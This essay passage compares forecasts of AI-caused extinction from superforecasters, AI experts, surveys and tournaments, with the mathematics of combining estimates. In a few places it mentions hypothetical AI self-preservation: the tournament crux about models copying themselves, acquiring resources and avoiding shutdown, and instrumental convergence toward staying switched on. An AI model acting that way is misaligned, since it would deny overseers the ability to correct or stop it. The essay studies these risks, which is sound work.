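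When researchers set the weights using correlations between forecasters' errors, estimated from past data, the forecasts got worse. In theory, a weighted average should beat a simple one, because it can give more weight to better forecasters and less to those who repeat each other's errors. Clemen leaves open why the simple average succeeds, but mentions that the estimated weights may be too unstable. With few past forecasts, a lucky forecaster looks skilled and gets too much weight. This matters for anyone who wants to give one AI researcher ten times the weight of another, because they have much less data than Clemen's economists had.

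Sometimes averaging hardly helps. In the contests studied in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the crowd's error averaged 20%, while a randomly chosen forecaster's was about 22%. The contests' winners had an error of 15%, but nobody knew who they were until the results came in. The paper attributes the high reputation of crowds to selective attention, since people report the cases where the crowd was uncannily right.

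### The US intelligence tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. Five university-based teams competed. More than 25,000 people made over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016).

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could update their answers until each question closed, after 102 days on average.

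The project's best method beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%. It beat the other teams by 40%. Better recruits, an hour or less of training in probability, and teamwork each added about 10%. Better statistics added 35%, partly by pushing the average forecast away from 50%. So the 60% margin compares a sophisticated way of combining forecasts with a plain one, and doesn't show that individuals beat crowds.

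AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also reports that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25–30%. Markets and averages combine opinions differently, so some of the gap may come from that difference in method rather than from what the analysts knew.

### Conferring with other forecasters

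The project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to discuss the questions in a team. Team members were the most accurate, even though discussion could have made their forecasts worse by destroying their independence. People who saw only the distribution came second, and those who worked with no information about others came last. AI Impacts reports that teams beat individuals by 23% and that ordinary teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%.

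This result complicates the case for collecting only independent impressions. Seeing other people's numbers helped forecasters, but exchanging articles, criticisms and reasons helped more. The project also trained its teams to demand good evidence and criticise constructively, which most people arguing about AI online don't do.

After the first year, the project called the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put 60 of them into five elite teams. The table shows how they did in the second year. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs, to match the usual 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions.

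| Second-year forecasters | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.035 |

In the first week of a question, superforecasters were already slightly more accurate than untrained individuals were in the last.

### How long the skill lasted

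AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If they had just been lucky, only about 2% of them would have been in the top 2% the following year. Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

A correlation of 0.65 still leaves a lot of room for luck. Someone two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better the next. The superforecasters as a group didn't slip back at all, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row. Their new teammates probably helped. Tetlock and colleagues say they have yet to test how well these people would have done without the flattering label "superforecaster", or how well ordinary forecasters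 would have done with it. The tournament is strong evidence that some people have lasting skill, but weaker evidence of how good each would be alone.

In the second year, a single superforecaster beat the project's algorithm for combining everyone's forecasts. With thousands of entrants, somebody was likely to have an exceptional year, so this doesn't mean an observer could have picked that person in advance.

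### When everyone makes the same mistake

An average can be badly wrong if most of its members make the same mistake. Suppose each of n forecasters is right on average, but their errors have a variance (mean squared error) of s². Suppose also that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make identical errors. The error variance of their average is then

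s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The variance of the average is the sum of the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) shared terms of r × s², divided by n². If r is 0, this equals s²/n, so the average of ten people has a tenth of one person's variance. If r is 0.5, the average of ten people has a variance of 0.55s², which is slightly more than the 0.5s² for two independent people. Adding more people can't bring the variance below r × s².

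| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that 10 people are worth | Independent forecasters that 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

This may explain the results of the economic contests. If we treat the 20% and 22% as typical errors, the variance of the large crowd's error was (20/22)², or about 83%, of an individual's. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between individuals' errors, so averaging their forecasts improved accuracy only slightly.

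Nobody can measure this correlation for people who estimate the risk from AI. It's unlikely to be low, though, because they talk to one another a great deal and all lack the same evidence about how a superintelligent system would behave.

### Small groups picked by past accuracy

The formula also shows that each added forecaster helps less than the one before. Averaging two equally good forecasters gives half the improvement that averaging infinitely many would, three give two thirds, five give 80% and ten give 90%. These fractions are the same for any correlation below 1. They are consistent with two studies in Clemen's review. One found that most of the gain came from the first two or three forecasters, and the other recommended consulting between 6 and 20.

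Since extra people add so little, leaving out the weaker ones can be better. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recommend groups of three to six well-chosen experts. In later work they tested groups of five in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and found them very accurate in a wide range of conditions. Averaging five people's estimates cancels most of the error that a larger group would cancel, without relying on one person who may only have been lucky.

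*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports that, among the millions of people who play fantasy football, small groups chosen in advance for their past results beat the larger crowd. Many players would have done better by copying one person who had done well before. Atanasov (2023) notes more recent evidence that the skill of the people in a group may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts.

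All these methods need past scores on similar questions. Applying them to AI catastrophe would mean choosing the five best forecasters of an event that has never happened. If someone chose the five by fame or eloquence instead, these studies would give no reason to expect the small group to beat the large one.

### One thinker's best weight

Now suppose a listener has the average of the ten forecasters above, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and then hears from one more thinker. Let t be the variance of the thinker's errors, v the variance of the group average's errors, and c the covariance between the two, which measures how far they err together. If the thinker gets weight w, the variance of the combined estimate is

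w²t + (1 − w)²v + 2w(1 − w)c

This is smallest when

w = (v − c) / (t + v − 2c)

If a thinker is exactly as skilled as each member of the group, t is s² and v is 0.55s². If the thinker's errors are independent of the group's, c is 0 and the best weight is 0.55/1.55, or about 35%. If they are as correlated with each member's errors as the members' errors are with one another, c is 0.5s² and the best weight is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11 (about 9%), because the thinker is then equivalent to an eleventh member of the group.

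If the group's average is 5% and the thinker says 50%, these weights give a combined estimate of about 21% for the independent thinker and 9% for the correlated one.

Adding an independent thinker's estimate cuts the error variance from 0.55s² to 0.35s², while adding a correlated thinker's cuts it only to 0.545s², so a listener who ignores the correlated thinker loses almost no accuracy. Finding out whether a thinker reached their view separately from everyone else therefore matters more than deciding whether an ordinary member of the field deserves a weight of 5% or 15%. If the correlation between the thinker's errors and each member's is above 0.55, the best weight is negative, and in practice the listener should ignore the estimate.

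The figures of 35% and 9% depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody's errors lean in one direction on average. If everyone is too pessimistic by the same amount, averaging leaves the pessimism in place.
- Everyone is equally skilled, and every pair in the group has the same correlation.
- The listener wants the smallest expected squared error, and "error" means distance from the best probability that the available evidence supports.
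- Everyone is answering the same question, which people who state a p(doom) often aren't.

No one knows the true values for AI, and Clemen's review suggests that precise-looking weights based on poor data do more harm than good. For a well-known thinker in the field who talks to its other members, a weight near 9% seems more reasonable than 35%. An outsider who worked through the arguments alone might be more independent but would probably be less skilled, which would lower the best weight again.

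### When one person should beat the crowd

Under the same assumptions, one person's estimate is better than the group's average if its error variance is below 0.55s², which means a typical error about 26% smaller than an ordinary member's. The required advantage shrinks as the members' errors become more correlated, and is about 9% at a correlation of 0.8.

A listener has to know about this advantage in advance. The superforecasters had shown theirs on dozens of questions. A person can also have information that the group lacks, like a government minister who knows that the prime minister will resign tomorrow. Hubinger had information of this kind, because he knew that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but it covered only one part of the question.

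A better forecaster shouldn't always replace the group. If a thinker has half the error variance of an ordinary member, the group average has 0.55 times that member's variance, and the two err independently, the best weight on the thinker is 0.55/1.05, or about 52%. The group gets the other 48% because its errors partly cancel the thinker's. A thinker would deserve all the weight only if they avoided most of the group's mistakes and added almost none of their own.

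### Questions that close in months

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes the deadlines of the tournament's questions as ranging from a few weeks to several months. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell toward chance by five years out. AI Impacts quotes him as saying there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Anyone estimating the chance of extinction this century has to look several times as far ahead.

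The tournament's forecasters could also start from base rates, or how often similar events had happened before. For a question about Berlusconi, they could look up how often prime ministers lose office within a few months. Trained forecasters recorded which techniques they used, and their forecasts based on comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique. Some of that gap may exist because questions with obvious comparisons are easier. But forecasters have no earlier AI extinctions to count, and they disagree about whether to compare superintelligence with a new machine, a new weapon or a new species.

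They also got steady feedback. The table above shows that every group's scores improved greatly between the first and last weeks of a question, as news arrived and forecasters updated. By the time similar news arrived about extinction, it might be too late to act on it. The mathematics forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned also showed that a good general record doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI.

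Finally, a tournament of this size can't show who is good at judging very small probabilities. If 199 events each have a true probability of 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time would have a Brier score of 0.000001, and one who said 1% would have 0.0001. Both scores look almost perfect, although the second forecaster overstated every risk by a factor of ten. An error that large could matter enormously to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

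## The 2022 tournament on existential risk: experts and superforecasters who did not converge

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried the tournament method on questions that won't close until 2100. They asked 169 people how likely AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity or all of it.

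Everyone in the tournament answered the same questions with the same deadlines, which avoided some of the problems that make published p(doom)s hard to compare. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humans dying within five years. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls that the team spent about six months on definitions (interview by Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

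The participants were 89 superforecasters with proven records on short-range questions and 80 experts on the various dangers, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she must have swapped the figures, because the same post reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI question.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups, and finally every team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage and had to explain them in writing. The institute paid bonuses for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

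### Paying for answers nobody can check

The institute could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions with deadlines after 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary scoring rule based on outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This suggests that people think carefully about a question when they try to guess a careful group's answer. But if the whole group is wrong about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the mistake.

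People with high reciprocal scores tended to put the risk lower. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts gave it 0.24%. That is some reason to lean toward low estimates, though the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what the others would say.

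### Three per cent and 0.38%

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
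| Catastrophe from AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' shrinks for later deadlines. It is 200 for extinction by 2030, 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100, so a good part of the disagreement seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous.

Karger doubts that experts give higher numbers just because they are bad at judging small probabilities, because experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids, where there is historical data, at about 0.004%. But the institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear war and disease. So a thinker's high p(doom) may partly reflect a general sense that the world is fragile. Listeners could check this by asking for the same person's estimate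 of nuclear extinction.

Forecasts within each group varied far more than the medians suggest. Superforecasters' initial estimates of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%, according to figures an institute researcher gave in the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Nearly all the AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. Someone who heard only one of these experts' estimates would have learned almost nothing about what the other 28 thought.

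The format of a question can also change people's estimates a great deal. In the institute's public survey on human extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its employees wrote, in a personal capacity, that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested that, and even a much smaller effect could explain an eightfold gap if it was stronger in one group than in the other.

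### Months of argument

Hardly anyone changed their mind. The institute reports that this was true even of the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. On the equal weight view, two groups who regarded each other as peers should have settled on estimates between their original ones.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support of this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

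The tournament's format probably didn't help the two groups converge. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants described waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had forgotten the argument by the time a reply came, and another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. One commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

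### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project to test whether better discussion would reduce disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger.

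Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

People quote two different pairs of numbers from this project. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Karger used that pair in his 2024 interview. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. In both pairs, "existential catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent dystopia with billions of people wouldn't count.

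Even the small change in estimates at the end had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both the concerned and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

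These disputes arose partly from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over a thousand years: the concerned group put the probability of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human lives miserable at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the 2022 tournament, too, both superforecasters and experts said they would give AI the largest share of any extra money or researchers for preventing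 such disasters.

### Which events would change their minds

The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, which are events, mostly due by 2030, that would most change someone's estimate. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

According to Karger, sceptics gave this about a 1% chance of happening, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. This also determines what they should think if it doesn't happen. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

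0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

This gives x = 0.091%. So sceptics would become ten times as worried if METR found these abilities, but they expected their estimates to be almost unchanged by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer to this question would, on average, shrink the gap in the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

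Some individuals could still expect their estimates to change a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person whose estimate of 25% would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the events that would change people's minds were mostly different for the two groups. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. They also said a war between major powers would change their view, perhaps because governments would race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics were looking for evidence of AI seeking power, or for new lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities, which dominate public discussion of AI, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

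Both groups would also find it informative if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected their peers to do so only if surprising new information appeared, which is a sensible reason to follow them.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

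Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
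| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Together, these four questions probably favour the experts by a factor of about 3, roughly what a single question gives. Language models improved faster than expected at almost everything, so anyone who had guessed this would have done well on all four. Multiplying the four factors (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) gives about 65, but that would be appropriate only if the questions were independent tests.

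On the climate questions, superforecasters were closer than experts. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, experts by more. Different people answered the climate and AI questions, but it looks as though experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth.

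Equal overall scores don't prove that the two groups are equally good at foreseeing big changes. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who assumes that little will change does well on such questions, and would keep doing well in every year before an AI catastrophe.

The organisers had hoped to learn whether people who made accurate short-range forecasts saw more or less danger in the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

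Karger had expected an unclear result. In his 2024 interview he said that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made nearly the same short-range forecasts. If two people make the same predictions for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and some of those divide superforecasters and experts more sharply. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and experts gave 9%.

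### Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts show the same bias toward slow progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions about AI from the previous 18 months with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

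Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined one of the institute's standing panels, where he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted less, but AI reached 94% by September. He thinks he went wrong by forecasting halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he didn't know whether to trust the faster one.

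Some people who knew the field made even larger mistakes. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

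The scoring is informal because Todd chose which forecasts to examine and some were imprecise. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so they misjudged AI's capabilities more than its effects on the world, and estimates of catastrophe depend on both.

### From the speed of AI to catastrophe

Being right about the speed of AI progress could support a person's p(doom) directly, because fast progress makes dangerous AI more likely this century and leaves less time to make it safe. It could also support the estimate indirectly, by showing that the person has good judgement about AI in general.

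The tournament gives a rough idea of how large the direct effect is. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. The organisers also asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI did arrive by 2070.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
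|---|---|---|
| From AI, as things stood | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

So if superforecasters became certain that AGI was coming by 2070, their estimate should rise more than fourfold. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high as theirs, compared with nine times before. These figures are approximate, partly because the second question was about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause.

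A listener who trusted the experts about the speed of AI progress and the superforecasters about everything else would put the risk at about 1%. To reach 6%, the listener would also have to trust the experts about whether people could control AGI, and the benchmark results provide very little evidence on that. The 2023 project also suggests that speed explains little of the disagreement, since its two groups agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100 but put the risk at 20% and 0.12%.

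The speed of AI progress does affect one of their other disagreements. A sceptic who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 assumes a very long gap between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. That assumption gets harder to defend each time AI reaches a milestone years earlier than forecast.

There is little evidence that good judgement about AI progress comes with good judgement about AI risk. If it did, the most accurate forecasters should have tended toward one view of the risk, and the 2025 scoring showed no such tendency. This was a weak test, though, because the scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

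The heads of AI companies show why skill at one of the two kinds of judgement may not carry over to the other. They have been among the best guides to the speed of AI, but they have the advantage of seeing unreleased models and deciding how much to spend on the next ones. Amodei can know that a model due in six months will be much better at mathematics without knowing anything special about whether a superintelligent one would obey people. His record on speed is a good reason to take his timelines seriously, but it adds very little weight to his 25% estimate.

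### Should experts count for more?

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, prices and wars. Karger says that if AI is changing the world very fast, only people at the frontier of AI may understand what is coming. The AI results support this, so experts should get more weight than superforecasters on any question about what AI will be able to do.

People with excellent forecasting records also disagree with one another about the danger. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of AI taking over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters gave about a 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill that many people, but trusting the best forecasters still doesn't produce a single answer.

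The tournament's experts weren't a random sample of people who understand AI. According to commenters on the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and that half of those who signed up then had second thoughts.

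A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project made a stronger argument against the experts, which was that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the experts' argument failed to persuade a group of smart people with good records and little to lose by changing their minds, which counts heavily against it. Another commenter had pointed out that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can just say it has never happened. This explains why the worried side's arguments are longer, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Still, the sceptics' reaction is good evidence only if a sound argument would have persuaded them, and it might not have if they distrust all arguments of this kind.

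Experts therefore seem to deserve somewhat more weight than superforecasters on whether AI will kill everyone, but not many times more. The exact weight has a modest effect, since weighting the tournament's two medians equally gives 1.7% and counting the experts double gives 2.1%.

The choice of experts matters much more. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3%, while the experts recommended a year later by Open Philanthropy's staff and their circle ended at 20%. The later project used a slightly broader definition of catastrophe, but that can't explain most of the difference. Replacing 3% with 20% raises the average with the superforecasters' 0.38% from about 1.7% to about 10%, almost entirely because different people chose the experts.

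## Surveys, standing panels and AI forecasters: what large groups estimate now

The tournament's 3% came from about 30 AI specialists, and a different 30 might have said 20%. Larger groups give a steadier figure to compare with one thinker's number, as long as the way they were recruited didn't predetermine the answer. The main sources now are a survey of thousands of AI researchers, a standing panel of experts and a set of AI models that make new forecasts every week. Their medians for an AI catastrophe this century or later range from 5% to about 12%, though they didn't all answer the same question.

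### A median of 5% from 2,778 researchers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15%. Each participant got one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

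| Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median estimate for extinction through losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and chance would produce a gap this large in the means less than 1% of the time. Naming a particular route to extinction seems to make it easier to imagine.

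Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Asked about two events that sound nearly the same, researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

Small changes in a question's wording can produce the gap between the researchers' 5% and a thinker's 10%, so a listener shouldn't read much into it. Such changes are very unlikely to turn 5% into Yudkowsky's 95%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines were misleading because the question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

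The figures are three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but people betting on the result on the prediction site Manifold were still waiting for it in March 2026, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three.

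The 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey suggest that the researchers surveyed would not put the risk much higher now. Between those rounds, the date by which they gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5% and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### The 85% who didn't answer

Critics have suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the worried minority didn't create that figure.

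Sceptics might still have stayed away. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part, including everyone would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which would leave it at 5%.

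The median is stable partly because many people answered exactly 5%. Someone who gives such a round number may only mean that the risk is small but worth mentioning.

Everyone on the mailing list had also chosen to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys like this one may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias the risk estimate in either direction, because people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason both to fear it and to welcome it.

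### Do the unworried know less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed researchers on what they knew about AI safety as well as what they feared. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

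Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Overall, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. This idea is behind Hinton's and Yudkowsky's argument with LeCun about control.

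Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their concepts, which makes sense if unworried people haven't heard the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so teaching it to everyone else may not change many minds.

Field's recruitment could also have created part of the pattern. Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. Suppose familiarity with the ideas and worry are unrelated among 100 other researchers. Adding ten safety researchers who are two standard deviations more familiar and 1.4 standard deviations more worried would produce a correlation of about 0.19 across all 110 people. The 1.4 figure is roughly the gap Field found between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated.

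The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project learned the other side's case well and barely changed their estimates, which is evidence against the idea that ignorance keeps people calm. But they took part because they were sceptical, and newcomers might react differently.

### A lecture audience at 50%

Some newcomers did react differently at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and with the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

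Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This somewhat supports Field's view that explaining the arguments makes people more worried. But people who have just listened to Soares may feel they ought to agree with him, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

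The estimates from before the talk are more informative. The median answer was already in the 40–60% band. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, in which the researchers' median was 5%. Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. AI had also improved a great deal since 2023.

Most of the tenfold gap, though, probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Soares's audience, 93% agreed before he spoke. Knowledge of the subject didn't explain who in the audience was worried, since newcomers arrived with about the same estimates as people who knew it well.

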